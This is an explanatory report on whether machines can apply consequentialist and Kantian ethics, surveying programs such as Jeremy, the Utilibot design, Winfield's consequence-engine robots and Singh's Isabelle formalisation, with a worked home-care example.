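# Whether machines can apply consequentialist and Kantian ethics, and the skills this would take

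## What it means to put an ethical theory into a machine

Machine ethics is a field of philosophy and computer science that studies how computers and robots could take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Much of its early work concerned two theories. Under consequentialism, an agent should bring about the best outcome. Under Kantian ethics, named after the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), an agent should act only on principles that everyone could act on. At first glance, both theories look like procedures for getting an answer by applying a principle to the facts of a case, so a computer might be able to run them.

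James Gips, an American computer scientist, raised the question in the 1990s in an essay on ethical robots, and Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed it in an AI journal in 2000. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview, Allen (2010) recalled that a leading AI researcher had put the ethical behaviour of machines on a list of problems where philosophers could help. Allen worked on animal minds, so he took his ideas to Varner, an ethicist. They began with the technical question of whether theories like Kant's, or that of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, were computable. In their book *Moral Machines* (2009), Allen and Wendell Wallach turned to a more practical problem. Machines were already approving card payments and allocating hospital resources, and most could not take into account the harm they might do. In the literature, an artificial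 moral agent is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account. The term does not imply that the machine is responsible for what it does.

### Consequentialism

Consequentialism is a family of theories that judge the rightness of an act only by how good its outcomes are. The best-known is act utilitarianism. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) defines an act as right exactly when no other act open to the agent would have produced more overall well-being. Eggleston lists the available acts, A₁ to Aₙ, and ranks the whole worlds that would result from them by the well-being each contains. If one world ranks first, the act leading to it is obligatory and every other act is wrong. If several tie for first, the agent may choose any of the acts leading to them.

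Overall well-being here is the sum of the well-being of every creature capable of it, at any place and time. Effects on strangers centuries away therefore count in full. Nothing but well-being counts, so breaking a promise or a law matters only insofar as it affects somebody's well-being.

No agent can observe the outcomes of its possible acts before choosing one. Many consequentialists therefore judge an act by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

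$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid A)\, V(o)$$

The expected-utility and actual-outcome versions can give different verdicts. Suppose an act has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 units of well-being and a 10 per cent chance of losing 200, while doing nothing leaves well-being unchanged. The act's expected utility is 9 − 20 = −11, so it is wrong on the expected-utility version. But nine times in ten the act would produce the gain, and it would then be right on the actual-outcome version.

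The formula also needs a value function V, and consequentialists disagree about what it should be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* distinguishes hedonists, who count pleasure and pain, from those who count satisfied preferences and those who use an objective list of goods. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, proposes a weighted sum of several goods, including happiness, knowledge, autonomy and solidarity, rather than well-being alone. A programmer has to choose one of these accounts and set any weights it requires.

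Rule consequentialism uses outcomes to choose rules, then uses those rules to judge acts. Eggleston defines its utilitarian form as the view that an act is right if it would be permitted by the system of rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, takes an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt in which a householder has hired a boy to mow the lawn, and the boy asks for his money. Brandt objected that, under act utilitarianism, the householder should pay only if there is no better use for the money. In Bales's sketch, a rule utilitarian compares rules instead. If people honoured agreements only when they had no better use for the money, agreements would soon disappear, and they are too useful to lose, so the householder should pay.

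### Kantian ethics

Kant's theory starts from the principle behind an act, which he calls a maxim in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A fully stated maxim includes the act, the circumstances in which the agent does it, and its purpose. A dishonest borrower's maxim might be, "When I am short of money, I will promise to repay a loan, knowing that I won't, in order to get the cash."

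The universal law test permits a maxim only if the agent can will, without contradiction, that everyone act on it. The borrower's maxim fails because if everyone in need made such promises, no lender would believe them, and a promise would no longer get anyone money. Later philosophers call this a practical contradiction, meaning that the act stops achieving its purpose once everyone does it. The test is easy to confuse with the rule utilitarian's reasoning about the lawn, because both involve imagining that everyone behaves the same way. But the rule utilitarian asks whether the imagined world would be worse, while Kant asks whether the borrower can will that world and still will the false promise as a means to the money. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, describes Kant's rules as resting on reason alone.

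Some maxims pass that test, but we still cannot will them as universal laws. Kant considers a man who is doing well and resolves never to help others in need. A world in which nobody helps anybody could exist, but Kant argues that the man cannot will it, because he may one day need help himself and would have willed that nobody give it.

These two kinds of failure correspond to two kinds of duty. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make false promises, forbids or requires a specific act. An imperfect duty requires the agent to pursue an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves open how and when. This difference matters to a programmer because a perfect duty gives something close to a yes or no for a particular act, while a duty to help others does not settle whom to help on a given occasion or how much to sacrifice for them.

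Kant's second main formula tells the agent to treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, always also as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because the formula does not forbid every use of a person as a means. A customer uses a plumber as a means to a working tap, but the plumber knows the terms and has agreed to them. The lender could not agree to how the borrower uses him, since the borrower's plan works only while the lender does not know about it. Kant held that his formulas express the same law, but a machine builder might find them quite different to work with, since the first concerns the form of a principle and the second requires some grasp of what other people are and what they have consented to.

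### A criterion of rightness and a way of deciding

An old objection to act utilitarianism is that nobody could use it. Bales reviewed several versions of this objection. One is that someone who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing and not rescuing a drowning man has in effect decided against rescue. A sharper one is that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian must first calculate whether to calculate, and before that whether to make that calculation, and so on without end.

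Bales answered that these arguments confuse two things a theory might offer. A criterion of rightness identifies what makes right acts right. A decision procedure is a method an agent can use to choose a right act with the information at hand. Act utilitarianism can be true as a criterion even if weighing up consequences is a hopeless procedure. J. J. C. Smart, the leading act utilitarian of the time, also confused the two, and Bales quotes him describing the theory as a method for deciding what to do. Bentham had been more careful. Bench-Capon cites his remark that nobody should expect people to do the calculation before every moral judgement.

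Railton developed the distinction into a positive view. He calls a person who always tries to work out the best outcome and act on it a subjective consequentialist. Objective consequentialism is the claim that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, whatever the agent was thinking. A "sophisticated" consequentialist accepts the objective claim and adopts whatever habits of mind do the most good, which may involve very little calculation. Someone disposed to help at once in emergencies will now and then do harm that a pause would have prevented, but the disposition can still be the best one to have if no available alternative does better overall. Railton holds that the harmful act is still wrong in such cases, even though it came from the disposition the agent ought to have.

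Railton takes the point to its extreme by imagining an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity horribly to the extent that people do not reason as Kantians. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Consequentialism could still be true, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether it is wise to accept. Some philosophers reply that people must be able to recognise and teach a true moral theory openly. Railton answers that this condition begs the question, because it exempts teaching a theory from being judged by its consequences.

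Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that the distinction fails for friendship, because a person who is ready to end any friendship that stops serving the overall good has the wrong disposition towards friends, even if they rarely think about doing so. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, makes the distinction more concrete by arguing that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

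If no computer can predict consequences well, that is not evidence against consequentialism as a criterion of right action. The machine a consequentialist should build might be one that follows fixed rules and never estimates an outcome. Railton treats the choice of procedure as an empirical question. Several of his reasons for avoiding calculation concern human weaknesses (a timid employee, for example, will never ask for a raise if he stops to think about it), so the answer for a computer could differ from the answer for a person. But anyone who claims that a machine can *apply* consequentialism needs to specify the procedure, because a program cannot execute "Do whatever produces the most well-being" as it stands, even though it may be a correct answer about what to do.

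### Building from principles or from examples

Designers have three broad ways to proceed, a division that *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) credits to a 2005 paper by Allen and others. The 2020 survey found 48 systems whose main focus was ethical behaviour.

A top-down design starts from stated principles, such as Kant's test or maximising utility, and the software derives what to do in each case. Allen sees it as a strength that the moral commitments are explicit and that the same rules can explain the decision afterwards. Misselhorn (2022) points out in *Artificial Moral Agents* that the hard part is applying an abstract principle to a particular case, and that it is also hard to decide where a utilitarian system should stop calculating, because an act's consequences have no natural boundary in space or time. A bottom-up design learns patterns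 from examples or feedback, roughly as a child learns manners before hearing any theory. Misselhorn thought such systems too hard to predict and explain to be used outside the laboratory. Today's language models learn largely from text and human feedback, and their developers have released them for public use. Hybrid designs start from a framework of given values and adapt it to the setting through learning.

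The philosopher James Moor drew up the scale that most of the field uses to classify machines as ethical agents. The lowest level in his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* covers machines that merely have moral effects, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, like a cockpit alarm that warns of the ground or a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount but has no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent can identify moral information in a range of situations, process it, and work out a reasonable course when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents, which he thought were sophisticated enough to matter and still possible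 to build.

Moor's scale is not clear-cut. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines an agent, and they count a system as explicit if its moral premises can be found in its programming or reasoning. But Moor allowed that a machine might acquire its ethics through neural network training, in which case nobody may be able to find those premises.

### The home-care case and four stages

This report uses one case to compare the theories. An automated home-care assistant learns that its patient has stopped taking a heart drug. The patient asks it not to tell her son, who manages her care. The assistant can tell him, keep quiet, or urge her to speak to her doctor. Misselhorn lists the values that conflict in this kind of care work: autonomy, privacy, physical health and the concerns of relatives.

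A machine applying a theory to this case would have to complete four stages. It must first describe the situation in terms that a principle can apply to. Telling the son can also be described as breaking a confidence or as alerting the person in charge of her care, and a theory may apply differently to each description.

The program must next apply the principle. For each of the three options, a utilitarian program would need the chance that the patient goes back to the drug, the chance that she stops confiding in the assistant, and a value for each possible outcome. A Kantian program would need a maxim for each option, including its circumstances and purpose, and a way to test each maxim.

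Then the machine has to settle conflicts. The British philosopher W. D. Ross introduced the term prima facie duty for a duty that holds unless a weightier one overrides it. The assistant seems to have at least two such duties, to respect the patient's confidence and to protect her health. An act utilitarian puts both on a single scale and compares the totals, so under that theory the task is to set the weights. Allen doubts that any higher principle exists to settle such conflicts. Without one, he says, duties, consequences and dispositions all bear on a decision and none is paramount.

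Last, the machine must act. "Press her to speak to her doctor" leaves open how hard to press, what words to use, and what to do when she changes the subject. The choice may also not belong to the machine. Moor observes that even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, the person could reasonably prefer to choose it themselves.

Designers can carry out some of these stages themselves. Bench-Capon says explicitly that the agents he discusses do no ethical reasoning of their own. In the consequentialist approach, the designer supplies the utility function and decides how the machine calculates consequences. In the Kantian approach, the designer finds the rules and the machine obeys them, which Bench-Capon concedes is a rather thin version of Kant. Such an assistant might behave well in the patient's home, but its designer would have done the describing and most of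 the weighing in advance, for the situations they had thought of.

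## The case that a machine can calculate the best consequences

Act utilitarianism looks easier to program than Kant's theory. It has a single principle, so a programmer does not have to decide what happens when principles clash. The principle is also a maximisation, and computers already do a great deal of maximising. A route planner searches for the path with the shortest travel time, and AI researchers commonly describe an agent as software that picks the action with the highest score on some utility function. The agent should work out the expected utility of every available act and take the act with the highest:

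$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A} EU(A)$$

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) argue that machines can follow consequentialism at least as well as people, and perhaps better, provided they have the data a person would need. They argue that people tend to estimate where a program would do the arithmetic exactly, and that a program can also be impartial and consider every possible action. Della Foresta (2020) considers a rule-based alternative and the problem of moral conflict, and argues that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine ethic.

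Consequentialism appeals to the roboticist Alan Winfield for a practical reason. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he points out that software can estimate consequences by simulating them, whereas it is much harder to think how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that consequences are also what we should care about in a machine. People do not care whether a thunderstorm has good intentions as long as it does them no harm, and the essay applies the same reasoning to a powerful AI system. Even an engineer who believes in strict duties for people could judge a machine by its effects.

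### Jeremy

Anderson and colleagues, a team of an ethicist and two computer scientists, put the idea into a program called Jeremy, which implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, a theory that counts only pleasure and displeasure. For each action and each person it affects, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converts the pleasure levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

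Suppose a user is thinking of moving a family dinner to a seafood restaurant. Three relatives will very likely be somewhat pleased, which gives 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4. A fourth will very likely hate it, which gives −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. The total is +0.8, so moving the dinner scores higher than not moving it, if not moving it scores zero. But the scale has nothing below "very displeasurable", so the total would be the same if the fourth relative had a severe allergy and was very likely to end up in hospital. Jeremy also takes only one amount and one likelihood per person for each action, so a user could not enter both outcomes of a drug that will probably help a patient but might kill her.

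A finer scale and more inputs would fix these faults. Lander University's notes on Bentham's calculus list four factors for a pleasure considered by itself, namely intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon it comes). Of these, Jeremy covers intensity and certainty, and adding duration would take one more question and one more multiplication.

A more serious limit is that Jeremy only does the arithmetic. The user lists the actions and the people affected, and estimates how each person will feel. If she favours her brother, she can give him a higher number, and Jeremy will add it like any other. Jeremy therefore supports the claim that a machine can do the arithmetic, which few people would dispute, but it is no evidence that a machine can get the inputs right.

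Its makers judged the theory consistent, complete and workable, but moved on from it because they thought it conflicted with ethicists' intuitions about individual rights. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, add that what people deserve depends on what they have done, which a sum over future outcomes leaves out. Their later programs use several prima facie duties instead.

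### The Utilibot and planning over time

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) is a design sketch for a household robot that would get its data from sensors, and it reports no working robot. The person at home would wear a monitor that sends the robot their heart trace, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and oxygen level. One network of probabilities would model the person's health, such as the chance of a stroke given high blood pressure. Another would model dangers in the house, such as the chance of a fall given a wet floor. A third would connect both to the robot's possible actions and give each outcome a utility, from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. A temperature of 104°F (40°C) might score −800.

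The last component is a planner that treats the household as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices under uncertainty. The model has a set of states and a set of actions. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s) gives the immediate value of being in a state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how things got there. A policy assigns an action to every state. Under the best policy, the long-run utility of a state is

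$$U(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\, U(s')$$

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Cloos's planner would use an algorithm called policy iteration. It starts with any policy, works out the utility of every state under it, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until nothing changes.

Cloos's robot would improve on Jeremy by accounting for sequences of events, which cause many harms. Mopping a floor, for example, is harmless until somebody walks across it. The robot would learn when people usually pass through the kitchen, and could estimate whether anyone will go in there in the next twenty minutes. Setting the discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sums finite, but it also gives later well-being less weight than earlier well-being, which act utilitarianism does not allow.

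Cloos knew the objection that nobody can calculate all the consequences for everyone for all time. Like Bales, he treated utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, and he proposed decision theory as the robot's procedure. Whether such a procedure can predict far enough ahead is a separate question, but his sketch shows how much the designer must decide before the robot predicts anything. The first Utilibot would maximise the health of one individual, using vital signs. Cloos chose these because they are measurable, but they are a narrow measure of a good life. The robot could not learn from them why a patient might want to keep a secret from her son. A second version would add pleasure and pain, and only a third would consider a second person.

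In a medical emergency, the robot would call for help and give the person an aspirin, which Cloos lists among its "non-threatening actions". Even that would be risky, because some strokes come from bleeding in the brain, and aspirin can make bleeding worse.

### A robot that simulates each action first

Winfield, Blum and Liu built and tested the robot described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). Its central component, the "consequence engine", simulates each possible next action and scores the result for danger, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the human scores 10. If it goes straight on, they both fall in and score 10. If it turns right, it may bump into the human before she reaches the hole, and each scores 4. When all the robot's possible actions are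 equally safe for the human, it takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human, so here it turns right.

The experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot had the consequence engine, and another, which could not detect the hole, stood in for the human. Every half second, a simulator on a nearby laptop could test about 30 possible moves, each for 10 seconds ahead. On its own, the robot with the engine avoided the hole in every run. When the stand-in was present, the robot with the engine left its route and intercepted it, also in every run.

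The team then added a second stand-in at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it had time to save at least one. Winfield (2014) explains in *On internal models part 2* that the robot sometimes "dithers". It starts towards one stand-in, detects the danger to the other, changes course, and reaches neither in time. Its successes depended on small chance differences in position and timing, which could make it detect one danger first. The team gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule, and because they wanted to see how the robot would handle a balanced dilemma.

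The 14 failures show that recalculating the best option every half second can do worse than picking one and sticking to it. They do not count against consequentialism as a theory, because when two rescues are equally good, either is right, and both are better than driving back and forth. The robot's calculations included no penalty for switching between rescues. If the planner compared whole rescues, as a Markov decision process can, there would be a reason to continue the one already started.

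The robot was consequentialist but not utilitarian. It did not weigh outcomes by probability, and it put even a small gain in the human's safety ahead of any danger to itself. Its designers chose the danger scores, and Winfield (2025) notes that the score of 4 for a collision actually represents the robots avoiding each other. He and his colleagues did not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical.

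### What came after

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to give real robots even limited moral principles, one by the Andersons and one by Winfield. Winfield's group later repeated its experiments using NAO humanoid robots.

In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and found far more discussion of utilitarianism than of principles such as "do no harm". They list several applied utilitarian frameworks after Jeremy. More recently, researchers have trained language models to learn from feedback in the form of utilitarian rewards.

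Some later work gives up maximising. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) describes an agent that gives each of its values, such as privacy or law enforcement, a weight that works as a minimum standard. The program checks every fact that an action would bring about against every value, and a fact that falls short on any of them is unacceptable. An agent with a high standard for privacy would therefore reject an outcome that fell below it, however good the outcome was for somebody's health, so it does not have to measure privacy and health on one scale. But the model does not yet choose between two acceptable actions, and Wyner and colleagues say they are not trying to find the best moral position.

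### The home-care case in numbers

The home-care assistant's choice illustrates the calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two outcomes matter. If the patient goes back to her heart drug, that adds 100 points, and if she stops confiding in the assistant, that subtracts 40 points. The expected utility of each act is then 100 times the chance that she resumes the drug, minus 40 times the chance that she stops confiding.

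| Act | Chance she resumes the drug | Chance she stops confiding | Expected utility | If urging works 45% of the time | If lost trust costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the son | 70% | 60% | 46 | **46** | **58** |
| Keep quiet | 10% | 5% | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Urge her to see her doctor | 55% | 10% | **51** | 41 | 53 |

On the original numbers, the assistant should urge her to see her doctor. It should tell the son instead if urging has a 45 per cent chance of working rather than 55, or if losing her trust takes away 20 points rather than 40. The answer changes at a 50 per cent chance and at a loss of 30 points, so two sensible people could easily make estimates on opposite sides of either threshold.

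The answer depends less on the exact estimates when the assistant plans over time. Suppose it can try one approach this week and the other next week if she is still refusing the drug, with the same chances each time. Urging her first and telling the son later is worth 51 + 0.45 × 46, or about 72. Telling the son first and urging her later is worth 46 + 0.30 × 51, or about 61. Urging first stays ahead after either change in the table, by 66 to 58 and by 79 to 74. The calculation is rough and leaves out the danger of going a week without the drug, but it supports the optimists by suggesting that some moral choices seem delicate only because somebody has described them as a single choice.

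The two kinds of input are still very different, because a hospital could find out how often urging works by following a thousand patients, but no amount of follow-up would show that a patient's trust is worth 40 points rather than 20.

### Which value function?

The scores of 100 and 40 points come from the value function V, which somebody had to choose. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, describe consequentialism as having numerous "free variables" on which intuitions conflict, and they see this as a serious challenge for anyone building a machine that applies it.

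The result depends partly on whose welfare counts. The table includes only the patient's. If we add 10 points for the son's relief at knowing the truth, telling him scores higher, by 56 to 51.

Another is what welfare consists of. *Moral divergence* (pedrochaves and Kaj_Sotala, 2013), a wiki summary of the debate, notes that a hedonistic theory needs a description of experiences from pleasure to pain. The definition of welfare matters in the home-care case. Suppose the assistant could tell the son without the patient ever finding out. If only her experiences count, telling him does not harm her, but if her preferences count, it does, because she asked the assistant not to.

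A designer also has to decide how to combine different people's welfare. According to the textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism*, classical utilitarianism accepts the total view, on which the total amount of well-being is what matters, but other versions need not. Suppose one policy leads to 100 people with a well-being of 8 each and another to 150 people with 6 each. The second has the larger total, 900 to 800, but the first has the higher average. Adding welfare across people also assumes that one person's units are comparable to another's, which the Lander notes call the main problem for Bentham's calculus.

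In an example from Bench-Capon, the right action depends on which values are chosen. His agents can work or play in the summer. Those who work have food for the winter, and those who play will die unless a worker feeds them. He admits that if pleasure is all that matters, a community might prefer a short and merry life to a long dull one. Working is right only if life ranks above pleasure, and he finds no decisive argument for that ranking in the consequences themselves. He takes it from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which food comes before self-fulfilment.

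A defender can fairly reply that this is no objection to computability, since the machine can do the calculation once somebody fixes V. But the claim was that a machine can calculate the *best* consequences, and the calculation works equally well for any V. If a programmer reversed the sign of every value, the same code would find the worst act.

Human utilitarians have ordinary sympathies and habits that partly protect them from a bad choice of V, since these may stop them from following the theory to a terrible result. A machine built only from the stated principle would have no such protection. Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics needs to draw on moral psychology as well as moral theory.

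### Letting people supply the values

A popular solution is to let V measure how far people get what they want. The Reducing Suffering essay defends this kind of preference utilitarianism as especially suitable for machines. Critics often say that a machine maximising some simple value would produce a result nobody wants, such as a dictatorship or a world so happy that it is boring. The essay replies that a machine that satisfies preferences would not do this. If people would rather it followed strict rules, it might even have to act as if it believed in duties.

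The answer works where people agree. But in the home-care case the patient wants secrecy and the son presumably wants to know, so the assistant would still have to compare the strength of their preferences. The essay allows for such conflicts by letting people rule themselves unless other preferences matter more. It also counts the preferences of mice and, to a smaller degree, bacteria, so somebody must set the weights for them too. The patient may also have stopped her drug because she misread the leaflet. A designer would then have to decide whether to satisfy her actual preference or the one she would have if she understood the drug.

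Designers could instead admit that they do not know the right V and give the machine several, each with a probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{i} P(V_i) \sum_{o} P(o \mid A)\, V_i(o)$$

A machine that is unsure about values has an advantage over one with a fixed V, because it has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose the designer thinks it equally likely that lost trust should take off 40 points or 20. At the average of 30, telling the son and urging the patient both score 52. Now suppose the assistant could first find out which figure was right. At 40 it would urge the patient and score 51, and at 20 it would tell the son and score 58. The average of those scores is 54.5, so finding out raises the expected score by 2.5 points.

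This approach still needs a way to assign probabilities to the value functions, and a common scale for them. Multiplying one function by a thousand doesn't change how it ranks acts on its own, but it would make that function outweigh the others in the mixture. If one theory counts pleasure and another counts broken promises, neither includes a way to convert between the two.

The remaining option is for the machine to learn V from people. Muehlhauser and Helm argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that it is difficult to specify what we want. If nobody can write the values down, perhaps software can infer them from what people choose.

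But choices depend on beliefs as well as values. Suppose the patient stopped taking her drug because she feared a side effect. She might think it has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would be terrible (−200 points), or a 50 per cent chance and would be unpleasant (−20 points). The expected loss is 10 points either way, so she makes the same choice. If the true chance is 5 per cent, she has made an informed decision in the first case, but in the second she overestimates the risk and needs somebody to correct her. The assistant could ask her, and more observations would help it tell which case is true, but neither would settle whose choices it should learn from, or how much the son's wishes about his mother's care should count against her own.

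## The case that a machine can run Kant's universal law test

To run Kant's universal law test, a machine would take a maxim, work out what the world would be like if everyone acted on it, and look for a contradiction. Some of the oldest programs in AI search a set of statements for contradictions. The machine would not need a value function, so nobody would have to decide how many points a patient's trust is worth.

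The test also needs no list of forbidden acts. Many machine ethics programs start from rules such as "do not harm". Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that under such a rule a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient does wrong, unless someone has added an exception. The test does not seem to need a forecast of an act's actual effects either. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, points out that a consequentialist program needs more data and computing time as an act affects more people, whereas a maxim has the same form whether the act affects one person or a million. A program that runs the test can also print the facts and steps behind its verdict, so anyone who disagrees can look for the step they reject.

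### Powers's consistency check

In an early proposal of this kind, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, suggested that a machine could sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. For example, it could forbid an act if its maxim fails the check, require it if the maxim of not doing it fails, and permit it otherwise. Powers developed the idea in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in 2006. There he asks only whether a machine could produce a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, and he adds that many people may do no better.

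One of the two difficulties Powers saw is that a consistency check alone may forbid almost nothing. "Everyone who needs money makes a false promise" is no more contradictory than "everyone who needs money wears a hat". A contradiction appears only if the program is also given the fact that lenders stop lending to people they expect to cheat them. Without such facts, the check would catch only maxims that contradict themselves, such as "I will keep my promise by breaking it", which people can rule out without a machine. Powers therefore suggested giving the program subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules.

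The other difficulty is that moral reasoning may be nonmonotonic, which means that someone may have to withdraw a conclusion when she learns new facts. In ordinary deduction, a conclusion that follows from three premises still follows when someone adds a fourth. But a person who promised to meet a friend for lunch, and concludes that she should go, will drop that conclusion when she finds a child lost in the street.

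Powers considers three ways the test could work. The simplest is for the machine to deduce what to do directly from the facts. The second is for it to use a logic of common sense, in which rules hold by default but have exceptions. The third treats deliberation as similar to belief revision, in which someone who learns a fact that doesn't fit has to decide which earlier beliefs to give up. *Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2018) shows that the technical side is manageable by handling conflicts between duties with answer set programming, an efficient way to implement nonmonotonic reasoning. But the programmer still has to decide which facts defeat which conclusions.

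### What counts as a contradiction

Whether someone can will a maxim as a universal law depends, as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard puts it, on what they can will without contradiction, and not on taste. But Kant's readers disagree about what "contradiction" means here, so a programmer has to pick one reading.

On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act becomes impossible once everyone does it. False promises fail because the practice of promising would disappear, so nobody could make any promise. The test works for acts that depend on a convention, but not for natural acts such as killing, which need only the laws of nature. Singh gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children so she can sleep. The act is plainly wrong, but it would still be possible if every mother did it.

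The teleological reading appeals to purposes that rational agents supposedly have by nature. Murder might be wrong, for instance, because as a universal law it would conflict with our natural purpose of happiness. This reading covers killing, but someone would have to give the machine a list of natural purposes, and people could argue over that list just as they argue over a value function.

Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if universalising it would defeat its purpose. The mother who kills her noisy child wants to sleep, which commits her to being alive, but if all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother might have killed her. In Olson's simpler case, someone who murders for money could not count on keeping it if everyone else did the same.

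Singh and Olson both adopt the practical reading because it handles natural acts without a second kind of contradiction or a list of natural purposes. They lose little in the standard case, since a false promise fails on both the logical and the practical reading, as Wright notes. The practical reading also suits a computer, because whether an act still achieves its purpose is a question of cause and effect.

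### Singh's proofs in Isabelle

Singh built the practical reading into Isabelle, a program in which a person writes definitions and axioms and the computer searches for proofs. A maxim is a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". The other definitions refer to possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A person wills a maxim if they do the act in every world where the circumstances hold. A maxim is effective for a person, s, if the goal comes about exactly when that person wills the maxim:

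$$\text{effective}\,(C,A,G)\,s \;\equiv\; \forall w\,\big(\text{will}\,(C,A,G)\,s \leftrightarrow G\big)\,w$$

A maxim is not universalisable if it stops being effective when everyone wills it. The universal law test can then be stated in one sentence: a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalisable.

Taken literally, "exactly when" means that a borrower who could also raise the money by selling his bicycle does not have an effective maxim, even if everyone else is honest. The practical reading would require only that the act achieves the goal, even if something else could too.

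Singh adds the sentence as an axiom to dyadic deontic logic, a logic of obligation whose basic formula, O{A|B}, means that A is obligatory in context B. Singh answers Powers's worry about new facts by tying each duty to a context, so that an obligation can lapse when the context changes. Other researchers had already built this logic in Isabelle, and Singh's addition takes about 100 lines of code. Singh also used Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples. It found a case where the original logic holds and the new sentence does not, so the logic did not already imply the axiom. It also found a case where both hold, so they do not contradict each other.

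The first application separates lies from jokes. Some critics say that Kant's ban on lying would cover a false story told for fun. Korsgaard answers that a lie works only if somebody believes it, while a joke only has to amuse. Singh defines a maxim of lying as one whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires someone to believe it. The argument also assumes a "convention of trust", under which nobody believes a particular falsehood if everyone utters it. If everyone wills the maxim, everyone utters the falsehood, so nobody believes it and the goal fails. The maxim is then not effective, so the axiom prohibits it. The argument does not carry over to jokes, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it.

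The next application is the best-known objection to Kant. A murderer called Bill knocks at your door and asks whether Sara is at home. She is, and surely you may lie to protect her. But if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing what people told them and would search the house anyway, so the lie seems to fail the test. Korsgaard replies that Bill does not introduce himself as a murderer. He supposes that you do not know what he is planning, so he will expect an honest answer even in a world where everyone lies to murderers, and the lie will still work. (If he did announce his plan, Korsgaard thinks you should refuse to answer.)

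Singh's three common-sense assumptions for this argument are that Bill believes you when you say that Sara is out, that people do not believe a statement they take to be a lie, and that once everyone acts on a maxim, people expect one another to act on it. Isabelle then proves that the lie is permissible. But Singh notes in a code comment that the proof uses none of these assumptions, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. The proof therefore does not reproduce Korsgaard's reasoning about what Bill believes. The axiom could not prove the lie permissible either, since it states only when a maxim is prohibited.

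The printed definitions have a more serious problem. Singh found that the axiom was inconsistent if it covered empty maxims, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". It therefore covers only well-formed maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. The condition is:

$$\forall w\,\big(\neg(C \rightarrow G) \wedge \neg(C \rightarrow A(s))\big)\,w$$

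In standard logic, "not (if C then G)" is true only when C is true and G is false. The formula must hold in every world, so a maxim is well-formed only if its circumstances always hold, the agent never does the act, and the goal never comes about. There is then no world in which everyone wills the maxim, so "whenever everyone wills this maxim, it is ineffective" is vacuously true, just as "all the unicorns in this room are asleep" is true because the room has no unicorns. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, including the joke. The printed proof about lying is consistent with this, because its steps use the maxim's well-formedness and its circumstances but not the definition of a lie or the convention of trust.

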